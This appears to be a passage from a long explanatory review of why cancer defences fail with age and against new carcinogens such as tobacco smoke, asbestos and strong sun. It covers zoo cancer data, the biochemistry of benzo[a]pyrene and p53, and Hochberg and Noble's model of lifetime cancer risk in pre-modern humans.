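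Mice thus gain mutations about 17 times as fast as humans. If that applied to each of six steps, it would raise a mouse's risk by a factor of 17^6, or about 24 million. Other defences would have to account for the remaining gap of about 30,000-fold. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in the number of steps, since Rozhok and DeGregori cite experiments in which the same type of cell needed different numbers of cancer-causing mutations to turn malignant in different species.

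Selection against cancer would produce low mutation rates in long-lived animals, as *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* explains, but so would selection against other effects of ageing. Cagan and colleagues also considered whether the pattern might be a side effect. Cells might divide more slowly in long-lived species, but the available estimates of division rates do not fit this explanation well, and division rates do not determine mutation rates across human tissues. Alternatively, selection for lower mutation rates in sperm and eggs might also lower them in the rest of the body. The link would have to be loose, because mutation rates in human body cells are 10 to 20 times those in the cells that produce sperm and eggs.

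The result may not apply to every tissue. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, a parallel study of blood stem cells also found a higher yearly mutation rate in mice than in humans, but the human cells had many more mutations by the end of life. In blood, a lower mutation rate only partly makes up for a longer life, so humans must rely more on the defences that deal with mutated cells.

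Zoo records allow a broader comparison, because zoos know their animals' ages and usually examine those that die. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) covers 110,148 adult mammals of 191 species, with post-mortem records for 11,840 of them. The share of examined deaths to which cancer contributed ranged from zero in 47 species to 57 per cent in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. A doubling of adult life expectancy from 16 to 32 years went with a rise in the risk of dying of cancer from only 2.8 to 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. If every species had the same defences and cancer took six steps to develop, that doubling would raise the risk 64-fold, as long as the risk remained small.

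*Towards a more robust comparative oncology* reanalysed the same records with different methods and also found no association between cancer deaths and maximum lifespan. Its estimates for body mass were less stable and depended heavily on how many post-mortems each species had. Zoo vets also rarely record tumours that did not contribute to the death, and captive diets or hormonal contraceptives may cause some of the cancers. These problems could easily distort the ranking of species, but they are unlikely to turn a 64-fold increase into a rise of about a third.

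### Selection on genes that act late

The selection shadow should also be detectable in gene sequences. Some mutations in a gene change the protein it encodes, while others are silent. Selection removes many of the protein-changing mutations but has little effect on most silent ones, so the ratio between the two, known as dN/dS, is low in genes that selection has strongly conserved. If selection weakens with age, genes active mainly in later life should have higher ratios.

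Changde Cheng and Mark Kirkpatrick tested this in 2021 with data on gene activity at different ages in humans, mice, mosquitoes and fruit flies. According to *Journal Club*, a commentary on their work, genes active late in life had higher ratios in all four species than genes active early. The late-acting genes also included a disproportionate number linked to cancer. A high ratio can also arise when selection favours new versions of a protein, but Cheng and Kirkpatrick saw no biological reason for this to happen more often in late-acting genes.

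Rozhok and DeGregori note that the more an inherited variant raises the risk of cancer, the rarer it tends to be. The formula q = μ/s predicts this pattern, and the dangerous *BRCA1* mutations are an example.

In 2026 the geneticists Melike Dönertaş and Linda Partridge reviewed the genetics of ageing in *Nature Reviews Genetics*. The Leibniz Institute on Aging's *Ageing in the selection shadow* (2026), a press release about the review, describes genomic data showing that genes linked to ageing are unusually similar in humans and other animals. Such similarity implies strong selection, but it is compatible with Cheng and Kirkpatrick's result, which concerns a different set of genes. Those genes act late in life and are candidates for mutation accumulation. The conserved pathways control growth, which matters in youth, so any harm they do later is a case of antagonistic pleiotropy.

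ScienceAlert, reporting on the review, wrote that studies of hundreds of thousands of people essentially confirm the selection shadow. The studies support the claim that selection is weaker on what happens late in life, but gene sequences cannot show whether a particular defence works less well at 70 than at 30. The list of cancer-linked genes also includes genes that drive tumours when they mutate, not just genes that suppress them.

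### What changes in ageing tissue

Cagan and colleagues had samples from several individuals in five species, and in each species the number of mutations rose linearly with age. Rozhok and DeGregori cite human studies that similarly found that stem cells of the liver, colon and small intestine each gained about 40 mutations a year. In these tissues, a person of 70 seems to gain mutations about as fast as a person of 30. The studies are too small to exclude a modest change, but they show no sign that DNA repair declines in step with the force of selection.

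An older experiment also counts against a general decline. Peto and colleagues exposed laboratory mice to a carcinogen and found that the rise in tumours depended on how long the mice had been exposed, not on their age. If ageing had greatly weakened their defences, mice that were older during the exposure should have developed tumours faster. Later researchers found that spontaneous tumours in mice become more common with age, but this result cannot separate the effect of weaker defences from that of accumulated mutations, because a mouse's age is also the time it has had to collect mutations.

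Rozhok and DeGregori think ageing promotes cancer by changing which mutant cells spread. The stem cells in a tissue compete for a limited number of places, and in a young animal they are well suited to their surroundings. Most mutations then give a cell no advantage, and its descendants die out or remain few. As the animal ages, the surroundings deteriorate and normal cells become less suited to them. A mutation that helps a cell survive in damaged tissue would have been useless in youth, but it now lets the cell's descendants spread. The next mutation then has more of these cells to occur in, so cancer incidence can accelerate even though mutations arrive at a constant rate.

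On this account, healthy tissue is a cancer defence because it restrains mutant cells, and it does so less well with age. Some of the best evidence comes from the gut. Rozhok and DeGregori describe work in which cells with a disabled *TP53* gene gained a clear advantage over their neighbours only under certain conditions, such as inflammation. Inflammation is common in ageing tissue, partly because cells that have stopped dividing secrete molecules that promote it.

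Rozhok and DeGregori also note that the most common cancers in the United States all begin to rise in incidence at roughly the same age, although the number of mutations they need ranges from one to at least ten. In the simple multistage model, a cancer that needs one mutation should be equally common at every age, and the incidence of one that needs ten should rise as the ninth power of age. Even the expansion of mutant clones in the blood, which can apparently result from a single mutation, is concentrated late in life. They conclude that ageing of the whole body determines this shared timing.

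A single mutation can also have late effects simply because a clone that starts from one cell may need decades to grow large enough to detect. It would appear late even if the tissue around it had not changed. Bieuville and colleagues note that multistage models that include clones' growth and competition fit the incidence data better than the original model. The shared timing of human cancers is therefore suggestive, but it does not rule out a multistage model with steady defences.

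Accumulated damage can also be mistaken for a weakened defence. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* mentions a theory in which the body's capacity to remove damage becomes saturated. Suppose the immune system can clear a fixed number of damaged cells each day. If more than that number appear, the surplus builds up, even though the immune system is as active as before. Measurements in an old animal would then show damaged cells escaping, just as they would if the defence were failing.

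### Cancer at the oldest ages

In both the United States and Japan, cancer incidence rises until about age 80 and then falls, both overall and when cancers of different organs are counted separately. This decline is a problem for the multistage model and for any theory in which defences keep getting worse. The risk of dying from other causes keeps rising at these ages.

Bieuville and colleagues think it unlikely that the decline arises because doctors investigate very old patients less thoroughly and miss their cancers. They also cite an analysis in which the decline remained after the researchers allowed for differences between generations. The people most prone to cancer may get it earlier, leaving a more resistant group among the very old. This probably contributes to the decline, but Bieuville and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it.

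Ageing may also remove some of the conditions that cancer needs. One study found that cells in four human tissues divide less often with age, which gives them fewer chances to acquire mutations while copying their DNA and to multiply afterwards. The same tissues in mice showed a smaller slowdown or none, which might explain why the evidence for a late decline in cancer is weaker in mice. One widely noted analysis reported that cancer deaths in mice fell to zero after three years, but a later correction showed that they level off.

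*Trade-Offs between Mortality Components in Life History Evolution* (Pavard and Metcalf, 2024) links the human decline to the arrest of damaged cells. An arrested cell cannot start a tumour, but it no longer helps to renew the tissue. As arrested cells build up, the risk of cancer falls and the risk of other kinds of failure rises. In the paper's preliminary model, selection favours some build-up of arrested cells as the best compromise between these risks. The paper also cites American death records in which cancer was negatively correlated with several other diseases of old age, most strongly with coronary heart disease. Such correlations can have other causes, and the model shows only that the mechanism could work.

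Williams predicted in 1957 that ageing should be a general deterioration and never mainly the failure of one system. If one system failed earlier than the rest, it would cause more of the deaths at ages that still mattered to reproduction, and selection would improve it until it lasted about as long as the others. Rozhok and DeGregori use similar reasoning to explain why cancers of different organs become more common at similar ages, since extra protection for one organ is wasted if another fails first. But the argument depends on selection being able to improve each system separately. If a defence protects against cancer by wearing out the tissue, the risks of cancer and tissue failure need not rise together.

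The cancer defences thus do not all weaken as the force of selection declines. Arrest suppresses more cell division in old tissue than in young, healthy neighbouring cells probably do less to contain mutant cells, and the mutation rate in the gut barely changes. If all the defences weakened with selection, cancer incidence should keep accelerating after age 80, unless too few dividing cells or susceptible people remained.

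## Why do cancer defences fail against carcinogens that are new?

Smokers and non-smokers of the same age have, on average, inherited the same defences, but smokers are many times more likely to get lung cancer. The selection shadow cannot explain that difference. Boddy, Harrison and Abegglen (2020), in *Comparative Oncology*, describe cancer defences as adaptations to the hazards of a species' environment, including its sunlight, toxins and viruses. Outside that environment, even an intact defence can fail.

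How a defence fails depends on the exposure. An enzyme may turn a fairly harmless chemical into a dangerous one, or an immune cell may attack something it cannot destroy. Skin with the right amount of pigment for one latitude may have too little for another. The body's own hormone levels may move outside the range in which its tissues evolved.

### How the body activates a carcinogen in tobacco smoke

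Tobacco smoke contains more than 60 carcinogens. One of the most studied is benzo[a]pyrene, a flat molecule of five joined carbon rings that forms when organic matter burns incompletely. It barely reacts with DNA, but the body cannot easily excrete it unchanged because it dissolves much better in fat than in water.

The body deals with chemicals of this kind mainly through a family of enzymes called cytochrome P450. These enzymes add oxygen to a foreign molecule, which makes it more soluble and gives other enzymes a place to attach a larger soluble group. The body can then excrete the product in urine or bile. Much of the benzo[a]pyrene leaves the body in this way, but Reed, Arlt and Phillips (2018), in *The role of cytochrome P450 enzymes in carcinogen activation and detoxication*, describe another route:

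1. Two of the enzymes, CYP1A1 and CYP1B1, add an oxygen atom across one edge of the molecule. This forms an epoxide, a strained ring that reacts easily.
2. A different enzyme, epoxide hydrolase, opens the strained ring with water. The product is more soluble and less reactive.
3. CYP1A1 or CYP1B1 then acts on this product and forms a second epoxide beside the first site. Chemists call the result BPDE.
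4. BPDE binds to DNA, mostly to the base guanine (G), and remains there as a bulky attachment called an adduct.

The mutation occurs when the cell copies the damaged DNA. The copying enzyme should place a cytosine opposite each guanine (G), but it sometimes places an adenine opposite a guanine with an adduct. At the next round of copying, the adenine pairs with a thymine (T), which replaces the original G. This G-to-T change is common in cells exposed to benzo[a]pyrene and in smokers' lung cancers, according to *Mechanism of error-free replication*, a study of an enzyme that can copy past the adduct correctly. *Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* says that the whole pattern of mutations typical of smokers' lung tumours resembles the pattern benzo[a]pyrene produces in cultured cells.

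Smoking also makes the body produce more of the activating enzymes. Benzo[a]pyrene binds to a receptor that switches on their genes, and *Phase I Metabolic Genes and Risk of Lung Cancer* reports that smoking can raise the levels of CYP1A1 and CYP1B1 up to tenfold. Making more of an enzyme when there is more for it to clear usually benefits the body, but here it also produces more BPDE.

A comparison of more than 5,000 tumours from smokers and non-smokers found that smoking a pack a day for a year adds about 150 mutations to each lung cell, according to the Sanger Institute's *Smoking a pack a day for a year causes 150 mutations*. The figure is 97 for the larynx, 18 for the bladder and 6 for the liver. These estimates may be too high for an average cell, because tumours descend from the few cells that became cancerous.

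Measurements in normal cells give totals of a similar size. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) sequenced single airway cells from 14 never-smokers and 19 smokers in *Single-cell analysis of somatic mutations in human bronchial epithelial cells*. Cells gained about 28 single-letter mutations per year of life in the never-smokers and 91 in the smokers. The smokers had smoked very different amounts, so the extra 63 a year can't be read as a rate per pack-year (a pack a day for one year). *Tobacco smoking and somatic mutations in human bronchial epithelium* (2020) found that smoking typically adds between 1,000 and 10,000 mutations per cell. At 150 per pack-year, someone who smokes a pack a day for 20 years would gain 3,000 mutations per cell, more than a never-smoker's cell would gain in a century.

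Smokers would not necessarily be better off without the activating enzymes. Reed and colleagues review experiments on mice that lack the gene for Cyp1a1, the mouse version of CYP1A1. The livers of these mice had four times as many adducts as those of littermates with one working copy of the gene, whereas they should have had fewer if the enzyme mainly activated benzo[a]pyrene. In a later experiment, mice without the gene took four times as long as normal mice to clear benzo[a]pyrene from their blood, and an oral dose of 125 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed them within 30 days. Cyp1b1 did more harm than Cyp1a1, and seemed to be responsible for activating benzo[a]pyrene in the spleen and bone marrow.

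In these mice, then, the dangerous route was a side effect of an enzyme that did more good than harm. The balance could be different in a smoker's lungs, because the mice received benzo[a]pyrene by mouth or by injection, whereas smoke carries it to the airways before the gut or liver can remove any.

### Why immune cells cannot clear long asbestos fibres

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into very fine fibres. Immune cells called macrophages try to remove inhaled fibres as they would remove bacteria. A macrophage wraps its outer membrane around a particle, seals it inside a compartment and releases digestive enzymes and reactive forms of oxygen there. This kills most bacteria, and the macrophage can also carry short fibres out of the lung.

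A macrophage is usually between 10 and 20 micrometres across, and many asbestos fibres are longer than that. When the cell tries to engulf a long fibre, the ends stick out and the compartment forming around it cannot close, which biologists call frustrated phagocytosis. The cell's enzymes and reactive oxygen then leak into the surrounding tissue. Because the fibre does not dissolve, the attack continues, and when one macrophage dies others take its place.

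The leaked oxygen compounds damage the DNA of neighbouring cells. The macrophages also release inflammatory signals that prompt nearby cells to divide and replace dead ones, so cells with damaged DNA keep multiplying. Some fibres lodge in the thin lining around the lungs and stay there for life. Mesothelioma, a cancer of that lining, typically appears several decades after exposure.

In 1986 J. M. G. Davis and colleagues tested whether fibre length matters by having rats inhale long or short fibres of the same type of asbestos. About a third of the rats exposed to the long fibres developed tumours, and none of those exposed to the short fibres did. The result fits frustrated phagocytosis, but it does not show that macrophages cause all the harm, because long fibres can also physically disrupt the chromosomes of a dividing cell.

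A macrophage's persistence is useful against bacteria, which die or escape within days, so the damage to the tissue is brief. The same response to a fibre that never breaks down can last for 40 years.

### Pale skin under strong sun

Sunlight has been around as long as life has, so it is a new hazard only for people whose ancestors adapted to less of it. Ultraviolet light damages DNA by fusing neighbouring bases, and when the cell copies the fused pair, it often puts a T where there should be a C. In dark skin, grains of melanin collect above the nucleus and shade the DNA. Biologists often explain the spread of paler skin at high latitudes by the need for vitamin D, which skin can make only with ultraviolet light.

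The enzymes that repair the fused bases work the same way in pale and dark skin, but they have more damage to repair in pale skin. Some damage goes unrepaired even in people who never develop a tumour. *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer* describes a study of normal eyelid skin in which 18 to 32 per cent of the cells carried mutations of a kind that can drive cancer, with about 140 such mutations per square centimetre.

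People with albinism, who make little or no melanin, show how much the pigment protects against skin cancer. In equatorial Africa they live under the same sun as their neighbours and share most of their ancestry, but many die of skin cancer before they are 40. Mel Greaves argued from such cases in 2014 that skin cancer could have been a strong reason for early humans to evolve dark skin. Abbatangelo and colleagues' objection that most skin cancers come late and kill few people applies to populations that already have some pigment. Early humans who had lost their fur and had little melanin might have died as young as Africans with albinism do now.

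### More menstrual cycles and more food

The body's own hormones can act as carcinogens. In each menstrual cycle, the ovaries release oestrogen and progesterone, and breast cells divide in preparation for a possible pregnancy. Each division can introduce copying errors and also multiplies any mutant cells already there. Pregnancy and breastfeeding interrupt the cycles. A first full-term pregnancy at a young age also gives lasting protection, probably because it makes many breast cells specialise and divide less.

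Women in industrial societies have far more menstrual cycles than women in foraging societies. A forager might start menstruating at 16, reach menopause at 47 and have six children, with pregnancy and breastfeeding stopping her cycles for about three years each time. She would cycle for 13 years, which is about 170 cycles at 13 a year. A Western woman who starts at 12 and a half, stops at 50 and a half and loses one year to each of two children would have about 470. In 1994 S. Boyd Eaton and colleagues reached similar figures, about 160 ovulations for foragers and 450 for American women.

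The resulting increase in breast cancer is much harder to estimate. Industrial life is sometimes said to raise the risk about tenfold. For a threefold difference in cycles to have that effect, risk would have to rise slightly faster than the square of the number of cycles. If risk rose in proportion to the number of cycles, the increase would be threefold. In the model that Eaton and colleagues used, it could reach a hundredfold by age 60. Nobody has cancer records for enough foragers to choose between these figures. Western women also differ from foragers in weight, exercise and alcohol use, and screening finds tumours in them that would go undetected in foragers.

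Measured effects suggest a smaller increase. In 2002 the Collaborative Group on Hormonal Factors in Breast Cancer pooled 47 studies and found that each birth lowered a woman's risk by 7 per cent and each year of breastfeeding by a further 4.3 per cent. The group estimated that if women in rich countries had as many children, and breastfed for as long, as women in poor countries did until recently, 2.7 per cent of them would develop breast cancer by age 70 instead of 6.3 per cent, a little more than a twofold difference. Reproductive patterns could still contribute to a tenfold gap, but other differences would have to explain most of it.

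Zoos provide some evidence that hormones themselves can cause such cancers. They used to give tigers and lions progesterone as a contraceptive, and many of the cats developed mammary cancer. According to Boddy and colleagues, the disease became much less common once zoos stopped using the hormone. The dose was artificial, so this evidence doesn't measure how much an extra menstrual cycle adds to the risk.

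Food supply is another internal condition that has changed, and it is easier to test. In *The impact of food availability on tumorigenesis is evolutionarily conserved*, Tissot, Guimard and colleagues (2023) gave zebrafish and hydras (small freshwater relatives of jellyfish) one of four diets that differed in amount and frequency. In both species, frequent overfeeding made tumours more likely to appear. Lean diets seemed to protect the animals but did not cure existing tumours.

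Tissot and colleagues suggest that hunger normally acts as a cancer defence. When food is short, healthy cells stop dividing and switch to maintenance, while precancerous cells keep dividing and die of stress. An animal with constant food would lose this protection even if nothing in its cells had changed. But the experiment does not distinguish this from the simpler explanation that well-fed tumours grow faster. The zebrafish also carried an added cancer gene that eventually gives almost all of them tumours, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary animals.

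### A defence that responds to any DNA damage

Some defences do work against carcinogens that no ancestor met. The most important is probably p53, the protein made from the gene *TP53*. It responds to the effects of a carcinogen rather than to the carcinogen itself. Cells make p53 all the time and normally destroy it within minutes. When DNA breaks, or when an obstacle stalls the machinery that copies it, sensor enzymes modify p53 so that it accumulates. It then switches on genes, including the one for p21, a protein that stops the cell from dividing. If the damage is severe, p53 can cause the cell to kill itself.

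BPDE adducts set off this response because they stall DNA copying. *Cellular Senescence Triggered by Food and Environmental Genotoxins* describes how they cause permanent cell-cycle arrest through p53 and p21. Bases fused by sunlight also stall copying, and reactive oxygen from macrophages can break DNA strands. p53 responds to a new carcinogen if the damage to DNA is of a kind that old carcinogens also caused.

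DNA repair is general in a similar way. The enzymes that cut out bulky adducts detect distortions in the shape of the DNA, whatever caused them, and they also remove bases fused by sunlight. *Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* finds signs of this repair in smokers' tumours, where mutations are less common on the strand that the cell reads when it uses a gene. That strand is repaired more because repair enzymes gather where the reading machinery stalls. Huang and colleagues also found that mutations built up more slowly in the parts of the genome that lung cells use than in the rest.

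Stronger p53 activity gives more protection against many kinds of damage. Nery and colleagues describe mice with extra copies of the p53 gene. Their cells were quicker to kill themselves after DNA damage, and the mice got less cancer. The mice aged faster if the extra copies were always active, but not if the copies were under normal control. African bush elephants have 19 extra copies of *TP53*, all incomplete, and at least some seem to strengthen the same response. It is less clear whether the copies spread because they prevented cancer, since one analysis suggests that most accumulated by chance.

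The generality of p53 has limits, however. A hormone that makes healthy cells divide more often does not damage DNA in a way that p53 detects, so p53 can respond only to the errors that follow. A mutation can also disable *TP53*. The preprint *Context-dependent selection sculpts mutational landscapes in the normal lung* (Evans, Calvet and colleagues, 2026) examined normal lung tissue from 202 people and found that cells with a disabled *TP53* had outcompeted their neighbours in both smokers and non-smokers.

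### Why most smokers never get lung cancer

Huang and colleagues cite estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of lifelong smokers never develop lung cancer. Smokers' lifetime risk is therefore 10 to 20 per cent, compared with roughly 1 per cent for people who have never smoked. Some smokers avoid lung cancer only because heart disease or another illness kills them first, so the estimates somewhat overstate how well the defences work.

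Even so, the defences stop almost every damaged cell. If a smoker's airways contained only ten million cells that could start a cancer, a lifetime risk of 15 per cent would mean that about one such cell in 67 million did. Evans and colleagues found cancer-related mutations throughout normal lungs. In one group, mostly smokers, the mutations in apparently healthy tissue looked much the same whether or not the person had cancer elsewhere in the lungs.

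Some cells seem to escape most of the damage. *Commonalities and differences in the mutational signature and somatic driver mutation landscape* reports that the airway cells of people who have smoked fall into two groups, one of which has about as many mutations as the cells of people who never smoked. The cells in this group may have been sheltered from the smoke or repaired the damage unusually well.

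Heavy smokers also have fewer mutations than their exposure would suggest. Huang and colleagues found that the number per cell rose steadily until about 23 pack-years and then levelled off, although the risk of cancer keeps rising. The turning point is uncertain, with a range of 10 to 51 pack-years, and 14 of the 19 smokers had lung cancer. People with unusually good DNA repair may be more likely to survive decades of heavy smoking, which could explain the pattern. But if mutations do level off as a person keeps smoking, something else must be adding to the risk.

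Inflammation is a plausible explanation. Smoke injures the tissue, which changes the conditions under which mutant cells compete, much as ageing does in Rozhok and DeGregori's account. Evans and colleagues found that smoking strengthened the advantage of mutations in some genes, including *KRAS*, and weakened it in others, which brought the mix of mutations closer to that in lung cancers. This evidence suggests that smoking both produces more mutant cells and makes the tissue less able to contain them.

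### Which of these cancers are mismatches?

Aktipis and Nesse give lung cancer from tobacco as their example of a mismatch, and *Mismatches with Our Ancestral Environments and Cancer Risk* (Greaves and Aktipis, 2016) adds cancers of the skin, breast and prostate. Such claims can be checked against the three criteria of Lea and colleagues: more disease in the new environment, a specific cause, and a known mechanism, ideally traced to a gene variant that past selection favoured.

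Lea and colleagues' clearest genetic case involves kidney disease rather than cancer. Variants of the gene *APOL1* protect against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and selection made these variants common in parts of Africa. In African Americans, who are not exposed to the parasites, the same variants raise the risk of kidney disease. The table applies the same standard to the four cancers.

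| Exposure | More cancer in the new environment? | Specific cause? | Bodily or molecular mechanism? | Variant that past selection favoured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco smoke | Yes | Yes | Yes | None established |
| Asbestos | Yes | Yes | Yes, though not the only one | None established |
| Strong sun on pale skin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for lighter skin |
| Fewer births and more cycles | Probably, by an uncertain amount | In part | Plausible | None established |

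Only skin cancer fully meets the criteria. Tobacco and asbestos meet them at the level of cells and molecules. The missing genetic variant is a weak objection in these two cases. Lea and colleagues point out that comparing people cannot reveal a gene's role if everyone carries the same version, and nearly everyone has the enzymes that activate benzo[a]pyrene and the macrophages that attack asbestos. Breast cancer is the weakest case because the first criterion requires a comparison with foragers that nobody can yet make properly.

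Few of these hazards are entirely new. Cancer is ancient, and Nery and colleagues cite a vertebrate fossil with cancer that is about 240 million years old. Benzo[a]pyrene forms in wood smoke and on grilled meat, and people were using fire long before they farmed. *Food-Borne Polycyclic Aromatic Hydrocarbons and Circadian Disruption* reports that food accounts for up to 95 per cent of non-smokers' exposure. Cigarettes changed the dose and the route, since smokers draw the chemical deep into their lungs many times a day for decades. Asbestos also occurs naturally in rock, but few people breathed much of it before industrial mining.

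Longer exposure might not have produced much better defences. About 70 per cent of deaths from smoking occur at advanced ages, according to figures Huang and colleagues cite, and mesothelioma usually takes decades to appear. Selection is weak at those ages. If human ancestors had smoked for 100,000 years, selection would have acted mainly on whatever harm smoking did to the young, and much less on lung cancer. Lung cancer in smokers is partly a product of the selection shadow, even though tobacco is the standard example of a mismatch.

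## How much modern cancer comes from longer lives and how much from new exposures?

A population can have more cancer than its ancestors did because more people live to the ages at which cancer is common, or because people get cancer more often at every age. Longer lives take people further into the selection shadow, while new exposures produce a mismatch. A smoker who gets lung cancer at 70 is an example of both, so individual cases cannot be sorted into one group or the other. But researchers can estimate how much cancer a population would have if only one of the two had changed.

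### A model of cancer before modern life

Hochberg and Noble made such an estimate for humans. Their model combines American data for 2010 to 2012 on the chance, at each age, that someone who has never had cancer develops it with the death rate from all other causes, which can come from any population with a known life table. They assume that people who get cancer die at a rate of 0.1 per year. This rate affects life expectancy but not the chance of getting cancer.

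Let c(a) be the chance that a person who has reached age a without cancer gets it in the following year. Let L(a) be the share of cancer-free five-year-olds who are still alive and free of cancer at age a. The lifetime risk is then

R = Σ c(a) · L(a), summed over all ages a from 5 upwards.

New exposures raise c(a), and lower mortality raises L(a). The table shows how changing one or both affects the lifetime risk.

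| Population | Cancer incidence at each age | Deaths from other causes | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States today | Modern American | Modern American | 40% |
| United States with lower incidence | 30% lower in adults | Modern American | About 28% |
| Sweden in 1861 | Modern American | Sweden in 1861 | 24% |
| Recent hunter-gatherers | Modern American | Recent hunter-gatherers | 13% |
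| Pre-modern humans, upper estimate | 30% lower in adults | Recent hunter-gatherers | 10% |
| Pre-modern humans, lower estimate | 80% lower | Estimated from prehistoric skeletons | 0.6% |

Nobody recorded cancer incidence in pre-modern humans, so the reductions of 30 and 80 per cent are assumptions. The 30 per cent figure comes from epidemiological studies that attribute 30 to 50 per cent of cancer risk in Western populations to lifestyle. The 80 per cent figure also allows for our ancestors' smaller bodies, which had fewer cells that could become cancerous.

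The lower estimate is probably too low. Hochberg and Noble themselves think the skeletal data overstate how many adults died young. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (Hill, Hurtado and Walker, 2007) mentions a comparison by Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan in which life tables based on skeletons differed hugely from those of every known hunter-gatherer group. Either all recent foragers live much longer than prehistoric people did, or the method of estimating age from bones is flawed.

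### Which change matters more?

Hochberg and Noble conclude that most of the difference in lifetime cancer risk comes from longer survival. If Americans died of other causes as often as hunter-gatherers do, their lifetime risk would fall from 40 to 13 per cent. If they lived as long as they do now but cancer incidence fell by 30 per cent, the risk would fall only to 28 per cent.

The two effects multiply, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between them. The drop from 40 per cent to the upper pre-modern estimate of 10 per cent is 30 percentage points. Survival accounts for 27 of these points if it changes first and 18 if incidence changes first. The same extra exposures add 3 points to the risk among hunter-gatherers (from 10 to 13 per cent) and 12 points among Americans (from 28 to 40 per cent), because more Americans live long enough for the exposures to matter.

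The conclusion also depends on how much lower past incidence is assumed to have been. If it was 80 per cent lower than today's, the change in incidence alone would take the American figure below 10 per cent, a larger effect than that of survival. The two effects would be about equal if past incidence was roughly 70 per cent lower.

Estimates of the environmental share of cancer lie on both sides of that figure. *Metabolomics and the Multi-Omics View of Cancer* cites estimates from 42 to 95 per cent, and *Cancer incidence trends in New York State* gives 70 to 90 per cent as the upper end of what outside causes might explain. These figures cannot be used directly in the model because they include cancers caused by sunlight, infections and other things that our ancestors also faced. Infections alone cause about 16 per cent of human cancers worldwide, according to figures that Hochberg and Noble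 cite, and many of the microbes responsible are old.

Some of the disagreement is about method. In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein compared 31 types of cancer and found that tissues whose stem cells divide more often over a lifetime tend to get more cancer. They inferred that random copying errors, or "bad luck", explain much of the difference in cancer risk between tissues. But the correlation would have been just as strong if new exposures had made every one of those cancers four times as common, so it is weak evidence of how much of the total is due to the environment.

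One reply to Tomasetti and Vogelstein used the tissues with the least cancer per stem cell division to estimate the unavoidable risk, and attributed any excess in other tissues to outside causes. Noble and Hochberg (2016) objected that in the multistage model the risk per division rises as a cell collects mutations. In a cancer with three steps, a tissue whose cells divide twice as often has eight times the risk, so its risk per division can be four times as high without any carcinogen.

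Height also complicates the estimate, because taller people have more cells and get somewhat more cancer. Hochberg and Noble calculate that a difference of about 19 centimetres in average height could alone account for the 30 per cent difference in incidence. People grow taller mainly because they eat better as children, so some of what the model treats as exposure may be an effect of good nutrition.

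In early life, however, Hochberg and Noble attribute most of the increase in cancer risk to new exposures. The risk by age 40 is about 2 per cent today, compared with at most 1 per cent in pre-modern humans. Few Americans die before 40, so a further fall in mortality would hardly change their cancer risk by that age, although it would greatly increase their lifetime risk.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the lower past incidence is one of the model's assumptions. Hill and colleagues report that 72 to 76 per cent of ten-year-olds in three hunter-gatherer groups could expect to reach 40. Early deaths from other causes could therefore reduce the risk of cancer by age 40 by about a quarter at most, from 2 to 1.5 per cent. A 30 per cent fall in incidence would reduce it only slightly more, to 1.4 per cent. Exposures clearly outweigh survival only if past incidence was much more than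 30 per cent lower than today. The model does show that survival matters far less before 40 than over a lifetime, so cancer in young people is a better place to look for the effects of new exposures.

### The 5 per cent benchmark

Hochberg and Noble also propose that if more than about 5 per cent of any animal population get harmful cancer during their lives, a novel environment is at least partly responsible. In the accepted manuscript, they wrote that a novel environment could "almost invariably" explain such a risk, but the published abstract has "to some extent" instead. According to the Santa Fe Institute (2017), Hochberg considers it likely, if not certain, that a novel environment has affected any species above the 5 per cent threshold.

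The benchmark is based on a survey of the literature and on the human model. In one set of zoo records, 11 of 37 species had rates above 5 per cent. Hochberg and Noble point to longer lives, hormonal contraceptives and viral infections in zoo animals as possible explanations. They found no undisputed case above 5 per cent that a novel environment could not explain.

Their definition of a novel environment covers almost every population that anyone has studied closely. It includes captivity, pollution, health care, selective breeding, inbreeding in a small population and new parasites. It also includes the removal of predators, which lets animals reach old age. An animal that gets cancer only because it has outlived its natural lifespan therefore counts as a case of novelty, even if it was exposed to no new carcinogen. So the benchmark cannot separate the effects of longer lives from those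 of new exposures.

Two wild populations show how hard it would be to find a counterexample. About half of the foxes on Santa Catalina Island, off California, have tumours. They are inbred and have ear mites, either of which would qualify as a novel condition. But foxes on two neighbouring islands are also inbred and have mites but have no cancer, so something else must be involved. In another survey, 23 per cent of 30 white-fronted geese had soft-tissue tumours, compared with less than 1 per cent in each of three other kinds of goose. Hochberg and Noble think this suggests an environmental cause, but concede that it would be difficult or impossible to identify now.

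*From humans to hydra* concludes that the only animals with cancer rates near our own live in conditions like ours or in habitats we have contaminated. However, its evidence comes mostly from pets, zoos, laboratories and farms, and it has too little data on many wild species to name even their most common cancers. The lack of known cases of similar rates in uncontaminated wild habitats is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

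Even the human model does not clearly support a limit of 5 per cent. Its upper estimate for pre-modern people, who by definition lived in their native environment, is 10 per cent. Hochberg and Noble call for a theory that derives the limit from first principles. They also suggest keeping animals in field enclosures, where researchers could follow every individual and control which predators and parasites are present. If a population there exceeded 5 per cent with its usual predators and without unusual infections, that would be evidence against the limit.

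It is easier to test the narrower claim that animals of the same species and age get more cancer in a new environment. Comparing individuals of the same age removes the effect of longer lives. In *Nothing in cancer makes sense except…*, Greaves (2018) uses human evidence of this kind to argue that ageing alone does not explain our high rates. The incidence of particular cancers varies between 2-fold and 400-fold from place to place and over time, and it also varies among migrant groups. Migrants take their genes with them, so a change in their rates points to the way they live. But a huge difference in one rare cancer may barely affect the total, so we cannot tell from these comparisons how much cancer overall is due to new exposures.

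### Cancer deaths among the Tsimane and the Hiwi

Small-scale societies provide the closest available measure of cancer under older conditions. The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia live by farming small plots, fishing, hunting and gathering. *Mortality experience of Tsimane amerindians of Bolivia* puts their life expectancy at birth at 45 years before 1990 and 53 afterwards. Infectious disease caused more than half of all deaths, and accidents and violence caused another quarter.

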